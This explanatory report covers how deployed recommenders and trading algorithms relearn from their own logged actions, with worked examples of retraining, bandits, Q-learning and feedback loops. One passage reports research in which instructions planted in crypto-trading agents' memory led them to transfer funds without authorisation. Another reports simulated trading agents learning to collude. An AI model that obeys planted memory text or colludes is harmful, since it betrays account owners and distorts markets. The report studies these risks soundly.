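# How recommendation and trading algorithms change through their own experience after deployment

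## How recommenders and trading algorithms learn

A recommender system picks the few items a particular user will see from a large collection, such as the next video, the posts at the top of a feed, or the products on a shop's front page. A trading algorithm sends, changes and cancels orders on a financial market without a person approving each one. Both kinds of program keep a detailed log of what they did and what happened next, and many operators use that log to update the program. The log is the program's experience, and it can change the program's behaviour even when nobody has edited the code or the stated goal. What the log can change depends on the program's design and learning method.

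### The recommender pipeline

When a user opens an app that plays short videos one after another, the recommender has a fraction of a second to choose from millions of clips. That is too many for a large model to examine one by one, so the system works in stages. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training recommenders, describes the three usual stages: candidate generation narrows the catalogue to a small subset using methods that need little computation, ranking scores that subset with a larger model, and re-ranking adjusts the order for factors such as variety, fairness and revenue.

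The social network X generates candidates for its "For You" feed with little computation, according to the documentation it publishes with the feed's code (X, 2026). One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another turns every post into a list of the same length, and the system retrieves the posts whose lists best match the user's. It adds recent posts from accounts the user follows, then filters out duplicates, old posts and posts by muted authors.

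Ranking rests on predicted responses. Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, describe a model that typically scores 512 candidate posts per request. For each post it estimates the probability of several actions, among them a long pause over the post and a like, comment or share. A formula then adds the probabilities up, each multiplied by a weight:

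score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

X's model predicts how likely a user is to take each of fifteen actions, and those that signal annoyance, such as blocking the author or reporting the post, carry negative weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like has weight 1, a reply 5 and a report −50. A post with probabilities of 0.10 for a like, 0.02 for a reply and 0.001 for a report scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. Another with 0.14, 0.01 and 0.002 scores 0.14 + 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.09, so it ranks lower even though the user is more likely to like it. Retraining changes the probabilities but not the weights, which the operator sets to reflect the feed's purpose.

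After the user sees the chosen items, the system logs the response. Clicks carry little information on a video feed that plays clips automatically. *Beyond a Scalar* (2026), a paper on short-video recommendation, explains that watch time has become the main signal instead because platforms can log it for nearly every clip shown. Each log entry records the user, the clip and the number of seconds watched.

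Retraining completes the feedback loop by refitting the model's parameters on newer data. LinkedIn's older ranker started from three weeks of feed data and then trained further each day on new data, keeping every impression (one showing of one post) that drew a click and a random tenth of the rest. Its replacement is also updated daily. Other companies update faster. *TAGR* (2026) describes a live-stream advertising system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company with more than 400 million daily users. The system trains continually on small batches of incoming feedback and periodically copies the new parameters to the machines that serve users. Companies have a clear commercial motive for updating their models. LinkedIn's new ranker raised time spent by 2.10% in a controlled test without daily updating, and early small-scale trials with daily updating showed further gains.

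A user's behaviour can also change the feed without retraining. LinkedIn's model takes as input up to 1,000 of a member's most recent impressions, along with the member's responses to them. When that history changes, the predictions for that member change too, even though the model's parameters stay the same. Retraining changes the parameters and therefore the predictions for all members.

In a simple video feed, for example, a model predicts the watch time of each clip, the app plays the clips with the highest predictions, and each night the operator refits the model on the day's log.

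### What trading algorithms do

Trading algorithms do different jobs, and how much they can learn depends on the job. Some forecast prices. In *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, the Dutch markets regulator AFM reports on a 2022 investigation of a sample of high-frequency trading firms, which trade for their own account at extreme speed. Between 80% and 100% of these firms' algorithms for shares and futures contained a machine-learning component, which almost always predicted a price. The models used hundreds or thousands of input variables, mostly from the order book, the running list of unfilled offers to buy and sell at each price.

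In AFM's simplest example, the model predicts whether the price will be higher one second from now, and a fixed, hand-written rule sends a buy order if it does. However, the firms regularly updated the weights that their models gave to each variable, and AFM notes that this can change how the algorithm behaves.

Execution algorithms carry out other people's trading decisions. Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 100,000 shares of a company by the end of the day. A single order for all of them would use up the cheapest offers and move on to more expensive ones, so the fund's broker uses a program that buys in pieces. A common design aims for the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which is the average price of the day's trades weighted by trade size. If 12% of a day's trading usually happens in the first half hour, the program buys about 12,000 shares then. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026),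 a review by an industry standards body, describes a version in which learned models forecast price and volume while fixed rules split the order. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) describes self-learning versions that also vary the pace of buying as conditions change.

Market makers quote a price at which they will buy and a slightly higher one at which they will sell, and they earn the difference. A market maker quoting $9.99 and $10.01 earns two cents when one customer sells it a share and another buys one. But market makers can lose money to better-informed customers. If the share is about to be worth $10.05, a market maker who sells it at $10.01 loses four cents. Better short-term forecasts reduce that risk, and AFM expects them to let market makers quote narrower gaps and stay in the market during volatile periods.

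It is less clear how many of these programs learn by trial and error rather than making forecasts that a fixed rule then uses. The 2022 investigation found none in its sample, though most of the firms thought the technique promising. FMSB's practitioners still place most trading AI in small modules of larger systems under human supervision, and the review's self-learning market makers are hypothetical. However, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, point to a Nasdaq trading system that learns this way and that the US securities regulator has approved. The 2022 sample was small, and FMSB relies on what its own members report. Regular refitting of price forecasts is therefore much better documented than trial-and-error trading.

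### Supervised retraining

The price forecasts and the LinkedIn ranker both come from supervised learning, which fits a model to examples whose correct answers are already recorded. The training procedure computes a penalty for the difference between the model's output and the recorded answer, then adjusts the parameters to lower that penalty. LinkedIn's ranker uses a penalty called binary cross-entropy. If p is the probability the model gave to an action, the penalty is −ln p when the action occurred and −ln(1−p) when it did not. A like therefore carries a penalty of 2.30 if the model had given it a 10% chance, and 0.11 if the model had given it a 90% chance.

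An operator can retrain a model from scratch, or start from its current parameters and train only on new data. LinkedIn's daily update computes the penalty only on new interactions, so older data affect the model mainly through the parameters they have already shaped and the histories it still takes as input.

A supervised model only makes predictions, so the system also needs a hand-written rule for acting on them, such as "play the clip with the longest predicted watch time." The model and the rule together make up the system's policy, which determines the action it picks in a given situation. Refitting the model changes the policy even when the rule stays the same.

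### Bandits and exploration

Bandit methods have the video feed play a clip to find out how good it is, a step that supervised learning lacks. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and has to learn which is best while paying to play. The study notes *Reinforcement Learning, An Introduction* describe a version in which the learner chooses repeatedly among k actions, each with a fixed but unknown average reward, and estimates each action's value by averaging the rewards it has brought so far.

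Suppose the video feed has played clip A 100 times, for an average of 12 seconds, and clip B four times, for an average of 9. A system that always plays the clip with the higher average will keep playing A, so its estimate of B will stay based on only four viewings. If the system plays B once more and that viewer stays for 34 seconds, B's average becomes (4 × 9 + 34) / 5 = 14 seconds, which is higher than A's. More plays of B would show whether it really holds viewers longer than A or the 34-second viewing was a fluke.

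Playing A here is exploitation, which means choosing the action that currently looks best. Playing B is exploration, which means choosing an action that does not look best in order to learn its value. The simplest way to mix them is called ε-greedy. With a small probability ε (epsilon), the system picks an action at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest estimated value. Exploration gives some users a worse clip, and a trading program that explores in a live market risks real money.

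### Reinforcement learning and the Q-learning update

A plain bandit treats each choice as separate from the next. The fund's buying algorithm cannot do that, because each purchase changes how many shares it still has to buy and may change their price. Reinforcement learning handles such sequences by learning a policy from rewards through trial and error, and it judges each action partly by the situation it leads to.

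Q-learning is one of its basic methods. As Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains it, the program keeps a table with an expected payoff for every pair of situation and action, and revises one entry after each step. The revision follows this formula:

Q(s,a) becomes (1−α)Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

The symbols mean the following.

- s is the state, a description of the present situation, and a is the action that the program takes in it.
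- Q(s,a) is the current estimate of the long-run reward from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards.
- r is the reward that arrives straight after the action.
- s′ is the state that follows, a′ stands for any action available there, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest estimate among those actions.
- α (alpha), between 0 and 1, is the learning rate.
- γ (gamma), also between 0 and 1, is the discount factor.

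The term in square brackets is a new estimate of the action's value, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The formula blends this estimate with the old one.

Suppose the fund's algorithm chooses every five minutes between a small purchase of 1,000 shares and a large one of 5,000. Its reward is minus the extra cost in dollars, measured against the share price when the fund placed the order. With two hours left and 40,000 shares still to buy, the table values a large purchase at −1,000, meaning an expected extra cost of $1,000 from here on (later costs discounted). The algorithm buys 5,000 shares at four cents above the starting price, so r = −200. In the new state, with 35,000 shares to go, the table has −1,000 for a small purchase and −1,100 for a large one, so the update uses the higher value, −1,000. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the bracket comes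 to −200 + 0.9 × (−1,000) = −1,100. The new entry for a large purchase in the original state is 0.9 × (−1,000) + 0.1 × (−1,100) = −1,010, which is $10 worse than before. If the entry for a small purchase in that state was −1,005, the algorithm now rates the small purchase higher than the large one, reversing its earlier ranking.

The learning rate, α, sets how far one experience can move an estimate. Dou and colleagues use α = 0.01 in their baseline simulations of trading algorithms, so an old estimate keeps half its weight after 69 updates. At α = 0.1, it loses half its weight after about seven. A high rate lets the program follow a changing market, but it also lets a run of chance results override what the program learned earlier.

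The same simulations used a discount factor, γ, of 0.95, so a reward fourteen steps away counts for a little under half as much as an immediate one. At the 0.9 of the worked example, a cost that falls an hour (twelve steps) later counts for only 28% of its size, so the fund's algorithm would learn to put off buying until late in the day. A designer who wanted the lowest total cost would set γ at or very near 1.

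Algorithms usually explore less as their estimates improve. Dou and colleagues let the probability of a random action shrink as e^(−βt), where t is the number of steps and β is 0.0000005. The probability takes about 9.2 million steps to fall to 1%. At one decision every five minutes of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, those steps would take more than 450 years, so an algorithm on this schedule would have to do nearly all its exploring in a simulator.

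Tables of this kind are practical only for small problems. Each simulated trader distinguishes 3,100 states and 15 order sizes, so its table has 46,500 entries, and it must visit each one many times. Larger systems replace the table with a neural network that estimates the values. Recommenders use related ideas. Kuaishou's advertising system learns from logged responses, but it also periodically generates candidates with its current policy and uses a separate reward model to estimate the engagement and commercial value they would bring.

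The values in a Q-learning table are mathematically guaranteed to end up correct if the program keeps trying every action in every state, the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, and the rules that produce rewards and next states stay fixed. Those rules change in a market where other programs are also learning. Dou and colleagues found that simulated Q-learning traders in such a market can end up colluding without any communication.

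## When a system changes through its own experience

The simulated traders learned to collude without being instructed to. Their designers gave them a profit goal and a learning rule, and the collusion developed from the trades they made and the profits that followed. In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) propose studying machines much as biologists study animals. One question they take from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen is how an individual acquires a behaviour, and the traders' collusion falls under that question.

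The article describes three ways a machine can come to have a behaviour. Engineers can build it in, for instance by setting the learning rate or arranging the layers of a neural network. They can also shape it by choosing the training data, so an image classifier's behaviour depends heavily on the labelled photographs collected for it. Finally, a machine can acquire a behaviour through its own experience. One example is a reinforcement learning agent that optimizes for long-term profit and learns peculiar short-term trading strategies from its past actions and the market's response to them. The other is a product recommender that keeps updating its suggestions as customers make choices.

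The trading agent learns from what happens after its own trades, but a customer's choice may not have been influenced by the recommender. If someone types "kettle" into a shop's search box and buys one, the purchase is evidence of demand for kettles, but not of how customers respond to recommendations. A recommender trained only on such purchases would be learning from data that other people produced, as the image classifier does.

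### A definition

A deployed system changes through its own experience when it meets three conditions.

- The system acted. It showed a clip, quoted a price or sent an order.
- The system or its operator recorded what followed, such as the seconds watched or the price paid.
- That record changed the system's later policy, so that it would now act differently in the same situation.

A video feed's policy has changed only if it would now make a different choice "in the same situation", meaning for the same user and from the same clips. If the feed shows different clips on Tuesday than on Monday simply because people have uploaded new ones, its policy has not changed. Keeping records is not enough either. A broker that stores every order for its auditors but never trains an algorithm on the archive has a system that has not learned from those orders.

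The definition is narrower than drift, which covers any change in a deployed system's behaviour while its code and stated objective stay the same. According to the AFM's 2026 report on capital markets, a self-learning algorithm's actions may drift without a change in its code because of changes in the data, shifts in how the market as a whole behaves, or feedback from the market. Of these, only feedback has to start with the algorithm's own actions. If a firm refits its price model after a central bank raises interest rates, the model's behaviour changes, but it would have changed in much the same way if the firm had not traded.

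That comparison tests whether the system would behave differently now if its own past actions had been different. Often, those actions account for only part of a change. A feed's log from one week contains users' responses to the posts that the ranker chose, but it also reflects that week's news. Retraining on the log changes the ranker in response to both, so the log alone isn't enough to measure how much of the change came from the ranker's own choices.

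### Changes with other causes

When a social network's staff double the weight that its ranking formula gives to replies, the feed changes at once, but the change comes from the staff rather than from users' responses. Rahwan and colleagues classify upgrades that designers release after deployment as engineering, along with the original design. A user who sees more quarrelsome threads at the top of a feed may be unable to tell whether staff increased the weight on replies or the ranker learned to predict more replies to quarrels.

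Outside events can also change what a system does without changing its policy. In April 2025 an account on X with just over 1,100 followers posted a false report that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 index of large US companies swung from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4%, before the White House denied the report. The AFM treats the episode as an example of trading models reacting together to one unverified item. But a program with a fixed rule to buy on good news about tariffs would have bought that day, and the same rule would make it buy again on the next such post.

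The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is harder to classify, because a program's own actions affected its later behaviour. US share prices plunged that afternoon and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to US regulators, a large trader had set a program to sell stock-index futures at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Fast traders passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The program's own sales also added to the volume. But its policy did not change during the day, so the same volume the next morning would have produced the same rate of selling.

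Rahwan and colleagues describe flash crashes as unintended consequences of interacting algorithms. FMSB attributes them to technology failures, made worse by the scale of automated trading and by very busy periods, and does not regard them as a result of AI. Neither explanation requires a program to have learned anything. A model could learn from a crash afterwards if a firm refitted it on that day's orders and prices.

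### Hard cases

Suppose that a video company retrains its ranker on its log every night, and that each morning an employee looks at the test results and decides whether to release the new version. The change meets the definition even though a person must approve it, because the employee only chooses between yesterday's parameters and today's, and the log determined today's. If the ranker had shown other clips and users had responded differently, the same employee applying the same standards could have approved a different model. If the employee instead deleted part of the log or altered the training goal, the new behaviour would also result partly from human choice of data or from design.

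A frozen model that reads a growing history is harder to classify. If LinkedIn stopped all retraining and only the member histories its ranker reads kept changing, the ranker could still show fewer posts about job openings to a member who had scrolled past forty of them. Showing those forty posts was the ranker's own doing. On one view, the ranker has learned nothing, because the rule that turns histories into rankings hasn't changed and the history is just part of the situation. On another, the history is part of the system, which accumulated it by acting and uses it to decide how to act next.

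The second view is more useful for explaining why a feed has changed, and under it this case counts as change through the system's own experience. It is a limited form of such change, because deleting the history would undo it. Engineers could also have tested the frozen ranker on invented histories before release, whereas they cannot yet test the parameters that next month's retraining will produce.

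Treating stored history as part of the system could lead us to count every program that keeps a running total as a learner. The pension fund's buying program, for example, acts differently with 35,000 shares left to buy than with 40,000 because of the purchases it has already made. But the number of shares left describes only the remaining task and gives no evidence about how well any purchase went, so it shouldn't count as experience.

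Language-model agents can also change through their own experience, even if the model's parameters stay fixed. These programs use the kind of model behind chatbots to plan and carry out tasks, and some keep notes that they read later. Suppose an agent sells a large holding of a thinly traded cryptocurrency all at once, notes that the price fell 3% during the sale, and splits its next sale into ten parts after reading the note. It meets the definition because it acted, recorded the consequence and changed its policy.

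An agent's memory can also contain text that somebody else planted, which can change the agent's policy even though it isn't part of the agent's own experience. The AFM describes academic work on crypto-trading agents that store logs, messages and data feeds as long-term memory. Attackers who inserted instructions into those channels could cause an agent to transfer funds without authorisation, and the effect persisted because the corrupted memory stayed in use. One memory file can hold both planted text and records of the agent's own experience, so an investigator explaining a change in behaviour has to find out where each entry came from.

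Whether a system has learned from its own experience can depend on where one draws its boundary. Suppose a fund runs twenty fixed trading programs and closes the three with the worst returns each quarter. After a year, the fund trades quite differently because of the results of its own trades. None of the surviving programs has changed, so the learning happened only in the fund as a whole, which includes the managers who decided to close programs.

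The managers could be replaced by software that moves money every night towards the strategies with the best recorded returns. This software would be a bandit, as described earlier, whose actions are whole strategies. It would change through its own experience even if every strategy under it stayed fixed. Rahwan and colleagues discuss a related process in which successful trading strategies spread between companies because developers change jobs or rivals reverse-engineer the strategies. They class this with natural selection, separately from what an individual machine learns.

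The last case involves two copies of the same program with different histories. Take the bandit feed from the earlier example, in which clip A had averaged 12 seconds over 100 plays and clip B 9 seconds over four. Both copies now play B once to explore. In the first copy, the viewer stays for 34 seconds, as before, and B becomes the favourite. In the second, the viewer leaves after four seconds, B's average falls to (4 × 9 + 4) / 5 = 8, and A stays ahead. The copies still have the same code and goal, but their policies now differ because of a single viewing.

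This is path dependence, in which the outcome depends on the order of early events, often chance ones. The difference between the copies may not last, because both will in time learn what B is worth if they keep exploring and viewers' tastes stay the same. Without exploration, the second copy may never try B again. Either way, the software's version number no longer identifies its behaviour, and test results from one copy may not hold for the other.

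### What deployed recommenders relearn

LinkedIn's daily updates and Kuaishou's small batches show that large recommenders retrain while in use. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), published by ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, gives a more detailed account. It describes one of the company's recommendation systems, which keeps training after deployment, using data as they arrive.

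To do this, the system has to connect each action with its consequences. Each user request gets a unique key. One stream of data carries the inputs that describe the request, and another carries what the user did, such as clicking on or liking an item. A joining program uses the key to pair the two into a training example. People sometimes buy an item days after seeing it, so the program keeps unmatched inputs on disk. The training machines read the examples directly and adjust the model's parameters.

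How soon an adjustment reaches users depends on which parameters it affects. Much of the model consists of embeddings, each a list of numbers that represents one user, item or other category. Any single example changes only a few of them. The remaining parameters are the weights of a neural network that processes every request. About once a minute, Monolith sends changed embeddings to the machines that serve users, but it sends the shared network weights only once a day, at a quiet time such as midnight. The system can therefore use what it learns about a particular user or video almost at once, while its general way of combining such information changes more slowly.

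This split is largely practical. The models usually take up several terabytes, so copying one in full every minute would overload the network and the machines' memory. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 100,000 embeddings of 1,024 numbers each changed in a minute, the system would have to send only about 400 megabytes. The shared weights change slowly, and the team saw no obvious loss from serving a version up to a day old.

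Some experience has little lasting effect on the model. Monolith does not create an embedding for a user or item that has appeared only a few times, and it deletes embeddings that have been inactive for a set period. A rarely shown video can therefore be watched a few times without the model learning anything specific to it. Operators set these thresholds to save memory, but the thresholds also determine how much of its past experience the system retains.

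Liu and colleagues tested whether more frequent updates improve predictions. They used a public dataset of advertising clicks covering seven days, trained a model on the first five and then replayed the last two in order, updating the model as they went. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen example with a click above a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing scores 50%. The model that never updated scored about 79.4%. Updating every five hours raised the score to 79.66%, every hour to 79.78% and every half hour to 79.80%.

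These gains are small, and they cannot have come from the model's own experience. The replayed log was already complete, so the model's predictions could not affect which advertisements people saw. The replay shows that recent data is useful when conditions change. Liu and colleagues likewise justify frequent updates by noting that a user's interests can shift from one minute to the next. They call this "concept drift", which is a change in the data rather than in the system's behaviour.

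The paper also reports a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models. Over seven days, continuous training improved AUC by between 14% and 18% compared with batch training, far more than in the replay. The paper does not state how old the batch-trained model was, and a badly outdated one would make the gain look larger. In this test the model did train on live responses, but the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from learning about its own choices and how much from keeping up with outside change. The evidence for frequent relearning is strong, but the evidence on how much of it depends on the system's own past actions is weak.

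It is also unclear how far these intervals apply to TikTok, ByteDance's best-known app. Liu and colleagues say Monolith is used in BytePlus Recommend, a product for business customers, but they do not name TikTok, and their description dates from 2022.

### What trading systems relearn

Dou and colleagues cite a Nasdaq system as a case of reinforcement learning in a real market. The system sets a waiting time and does not buy or sell anything. The details are in Nasdaq's own description, which the SEC, the US securities regulator, reproduces in its approval order, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2023).

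The system sets the wait for a Nasdaq order type designed for investors who are not in a hurry. Their orders stay hidden and, after a short wait, can trade halfway between the best buying and selling prices in the national market. The wait protects investors from faster traders who can see that the price is about to move, but investors miss chances to trade if it is too long. Nasdaq set the wait at half a second in 2018 and cut it to 10 milliseconds in 2020. Under the new system, it starts each day at 1.25 milliseconds. Every 30 seconds, separately for each share, the system keeps the wait the same or changes it by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds. In normal conditions, the wait stays between 0.25 and 2.5 milliseconds.

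The program uses a fixed policy to set a waiting time that changes every 30 seconds. The changes are responses to 142 kinds of market data, not the result of learning during the day. Nasdaq states that between retrainings the program should make the same decision on two different days if the facts are the same.

The system learns offline. Nasdaq trained the first version in a simulation based on data from the first quarter of 2022, covering 380 of the 6,257 shares and other securities involved. The model earned rewards for filling more orders and for reducing the price moves that hurt an investor just after a trade. Now that the system is in use, Nasdaq retrains it every week on more recent data, outside market hours. Each retraining starts from the existing model, and Nasdaq releases the new version only if it does better on the same two goals.

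This weekly cycle fits the definition because the recent data include the book of these orders, and the program's own waiting times helped determine when those orders could trade. The data also include public market prices, but a delay of a millisecond or two on one order type has little effect on those. Each new version therefore reflects some of the program's own experience and a good deal of outside change.

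The approval order separates design from learning, much as Rahwan and colleagues do. Nasdaq needs the SEC's permission to change the kinds of data the model uses, the range of waiting times or the size of the steps. Retraining can change the weight the model gives to each kind of data without that permission.

Nasdaq finished rolling out the system in the second quarter of 2024. Basar (2024) reported in *Nasdaq Finalizes Rollout of AI Order Type* that the exchange's chief executive, Adena Friedman, put the gains at 20% in both trading volume and the share of orders filled. Those figures cover the whole redesign, so they do not isolate the effect of weekly retraining. Nasdaq committed to publishing regular statistics on the results and to keeping every version of the model. It makes the old versions available only to the SEC, on request, so outsiders cannot compare one week's policy with the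 next.

Evidence on firms that trade for their own profit is thinner. The Dutch regulator AFM's 2022 investigation covered four major proprietary traders. The AFM said these firms regularly updated their models' weights, but not how often. It also cautioned that its findings were not representative of high-frequency trading in general.

Even frequent updates would not show that these models learn from their own experience, because most of the order-book activity they use comes from other traders. A firm that refits such a model learns mainly from the market's past. It learns from its own past only to the extent that its orders moved prices or changed how others traded. A program that refits on the prices and profits of its own orders would be a much clearer case of learning from experience.

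The AFM's 2026 report on capital markets goes further than the earlier study it cites when it describes a shift from fixed rules to "adaptive systems that learn in real-time". In that study, hand-written rules still acted on the forecasts, and regular refitting could mean every minute or every month.

Statements from 2026 also differ on how common self-learning systems are. In February, FMSB concluded from what its members had told it that greater autonomy and adaptive behaviour were "not currently observed in market-facing applications". The AFM wrote in April that firms "may" deploy self-learning algorithms to generate trading signals and improve execution, which leaves open how many do, and that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not widespread. FMSB's members have an interest in showing that their systems are under control. Nasdaq's order type is also evidence against a literal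 reading of FMSB's conclusion, since it affects live orders and its policy can change every week, although it belongs to an exchange rather than a trading firm.

In April 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that financial firms did not appear to have adopted generative or agentic AI in ways that would threaten the financial system as a whole. She expected the risks to grow, possibly fast, because firms intended to use more of these tools. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. In November, St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* that traders expected the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to protect their jobs for some time.

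Surveys of adoption give larger numbers, but they measure how many firms use AI, not how many have systems that learn from their own experience. The AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026) covered 323 institutions and found that 53% used AI or aimed to do so within a year. The share reached 75% among large fund managers and proprietary traders, and the traders used AI to analyse data, predict prices and improve their strategies. Such a survey would count a firm whose frozen language model summarises company reports, even though the model learns nothing from its use, and might leave out one that meets every condition of the definition by refitting a simple statistical formula every night on the results of its own trades.

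How many trading systems retrain on the results of their own trades, and how often, remains unknown. In 2026, the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority ran a new survey of AI use, which was due to close on 31 July. The law firm Burges Salmon (2026) expected results by the end of the year.

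## Recommenders that learn from what they chose to show

A video feed logs how people respond to the videos it plays, but it has no record of how they would have responded to the videos it passed over. This is selective feedback. Each retraining therefore brings plenty of new evidence about the system's current favourites and little or none about everything else. (A trading program that drops a strategy after a few early losses has the same gap in its records.)

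### How an early mistake can last

Suppose a feed has two new videos. If it showed them to everyone, 10% of people would click on video A and 12% on video B. So far it has shown each to 100 people, and by chance A has 12 clicks and B only 9. With 100 showings each, A will be ahead nearly three times in ten, despite being the worse video.

The feed always shows the video with the higher estimated click rate, and its operator updates the estimates every night, after 10,000 showings. On the first day all 10,000 go to A, which earns about 1,000 clicks. A's estimate falls from 12% to (12 + 1,000) / 10,100, or 10.02%. B's estimate stays at 9%, because nobody has seen B since the trial. A is still ahead, so the feed shows only A again the next day. More data about A doesn't correct B's estimate, so the feed keeps earning about 200 fewer clicks a day than it would by showing B.

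The feed initially overrated A and underrated B. Showing A corrected the first mistake, but the feed stopped showing B, so it stopped collecting the evidence that would have revealed the second.

Faster updating would help a little, through luck. If the feed recalculated after every showing, A's estimate would rest on a small sample for a while. There is roughly an even chance that a bad run would push the estimate below 9% at some point, and the feed would then show B again.

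Exploration is more dependable. Suppose the feed gives B 5% of the 10,000 showings whatever its estimate. Those 500 showings should bring B about 60 clicks, which would raise its estimate to (9 + 60) / 600, or 11.5%. A gets the other 9,500 showings and again ends up near 10%, so the feed now favors B. About one time in eight, B will still be behind after the first day by chance, so the feed has to keep exploring.

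Real rankers reduce this problem by sharing information across videos. A model that uses a video's topic and creator, for example, can learn about B from similar videos. But if the feed rarely shows a user videos of that kind, the model has the same problem with the whole category.

This may have happened on one of China's largest short-video platforms. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign against late-night viewing that the platform ran for about a week in 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the ranker added a bonus to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m., until one appeared in the user's feed. Late-night use among these users rose by 14.75%, and their use of the app stayed higher for weeks after the bonus ended.

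Luo and colleagues argue that the ranker had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos and rarely showed them any, so ordinary use produced too few responses to correct the estimate. The sleep reminders supplied those responses, and the ranker kept recommending related videos afterwards. Because users were randomly assigned, the campaign very likely caused the extra viewing. Luo and colleagues' explanation is less certain, because they used changes in feeds and viewing to infer what the ranker had learned, and changes in users' own tastes could have contributed. The intervention was also small relative to its effect. Only 18.48% of treated users received a reminder, compared with 2.26% of the control group, and the bonus gave each treated user at most one showing.

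### Kinds of feedback loop

Selective feedback is one of several ways a system's decisions can affect the data it later receives. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five feedback loops by what the decision affects.

- In a sampling loop, it affects who appears in the data. If a voice assistant works badly for non-native speakers, they stop using it, and later training data come mostly from native speakers.
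- In an individual loop, it changes the people themselves, as when recommended news articles shift a reader's political opinions.
- In a feature loop, it changes what the system has on record about a person. Someone's viewing history reflects what the feed offered, even if their interests never moved.
- In an outcome loop, it changes the result before anyone observes it. A lender who charges a risky borrower more interest makes default more likely.
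- In a machine-learning model loop, it determines which examples enter the data for training or testing. The neglected video B is a case of this.

In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) apply the classification to recommenders and point out that the same one-sided feedback can enter the test data. An operator who checks the two-video feed against last week's log will find that it predicts clicks very well, because nearly every row in the log is about A.

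Several loops can run at once. Theoretical work on runaway recommendation usually combines the model loop with the individual loop, so that the system learns about the user while the user changes.

### Degenerate loops

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) formally describes how such a combination can lead to extremes. In the paper's model, μₜ(a) is a user's interest in item a at time t, which is high if the user likes the item and negative if the user dislikes it. The total change since the start is the distance ‖μₜ − μ₀‖, the square root of the summed squared changes over all items. The user's interests are weakly degenerate if this distance is certain to exceed any given bound at some point. They are strongly degenerate if the distance is certain to exceed any given bound and eventually stay above it.

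The simplest version has one item and a fixed rule for how each showing changes the user's interest:

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

A positive k means that each showing strengthens an interest in proportion to its current strength. If k is 0.01 and b is 0, an interest of 1 doubles after 70 showings and passes 20,000 after 1,000. A slightly negative k means that a strong interest fades back to a normal level. If k is −0.1 and b is 0.1, the interest settles at 1 wherever it starts. Whether the loop degenerates therefore depends on the assumption made about how exposure changes people's interests.

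Jiang and colleagues also prove results for interests that move partly at random, provided that the system never stops showing the item. Weak degeneracy follows if an interest above some threshold always has a chance of rising further and one below it always has a chance of falling further. This condition is mild enough that even an interest that tends to return to normal can meet it, if its rare swings eventually exceed any limit. Strong degeneracy also requires that the size of each step is bounded and that, on average, very high interests rise and very low ones fall by at least some fixed amount.

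The recommender determines how quickly a user's interests become extreme, because it decides how often the user sees each item. In the paper's simulations, each system chose five items at a time from 100 over 5,000 steps. Interests became extreme fastest under a system built to pick the items in which the user's interest was changing fastest, followed by one that knew the user's interests exactly and always showed the top five. Two bandit methods were slower, and random recommendation was slowest. Under every method except random recommendation, the feed soon narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew most with exposure.

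When the researchers added small random errors to the perfectly informed system's scores, interests degenerated faster because the errors led it to show items whose appeal grew faster. Larger errors slowed the process down. Adding new items helped more reliably, since a system with enough of them can limit how often it repeats each one. To guarantee such a limit, the number of items must grow at least in proportion to time. The perfectly informed system degenerated even when the number grew this fast, because it kept showing the items it scored highest.

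The two-video feed fails because it has too little data about B, and more data would fix it. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, the damage occurs because the recommender has learned the user's interests and follows them too closely. Exploration that fixes the first problem may therefore do little for the second.

### Simulations of repeated retraining

People's behaviour can become more alike without their tastes changing. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated communities of 100 users with fixed preferences. At each step, every user consumed one item and ten new items arrived. They compared four standard recommenders with random recommendations and with ideal ones, which ranked items by their true value to each user.

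They measured similarity with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two users have both consumed divided by the number that either has. Two people who have each watched ten videos, five in common, score 5/15, or 0.33. When the recommenders trained only once, similar users became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations and then drifted back. When the recommenders retrained at every step on all the data so far, users became more alike than under ideal recommendations, and the effect kept growing without a matching gain in value to them. The users who got the least value from the system tended to be the most homogenised.

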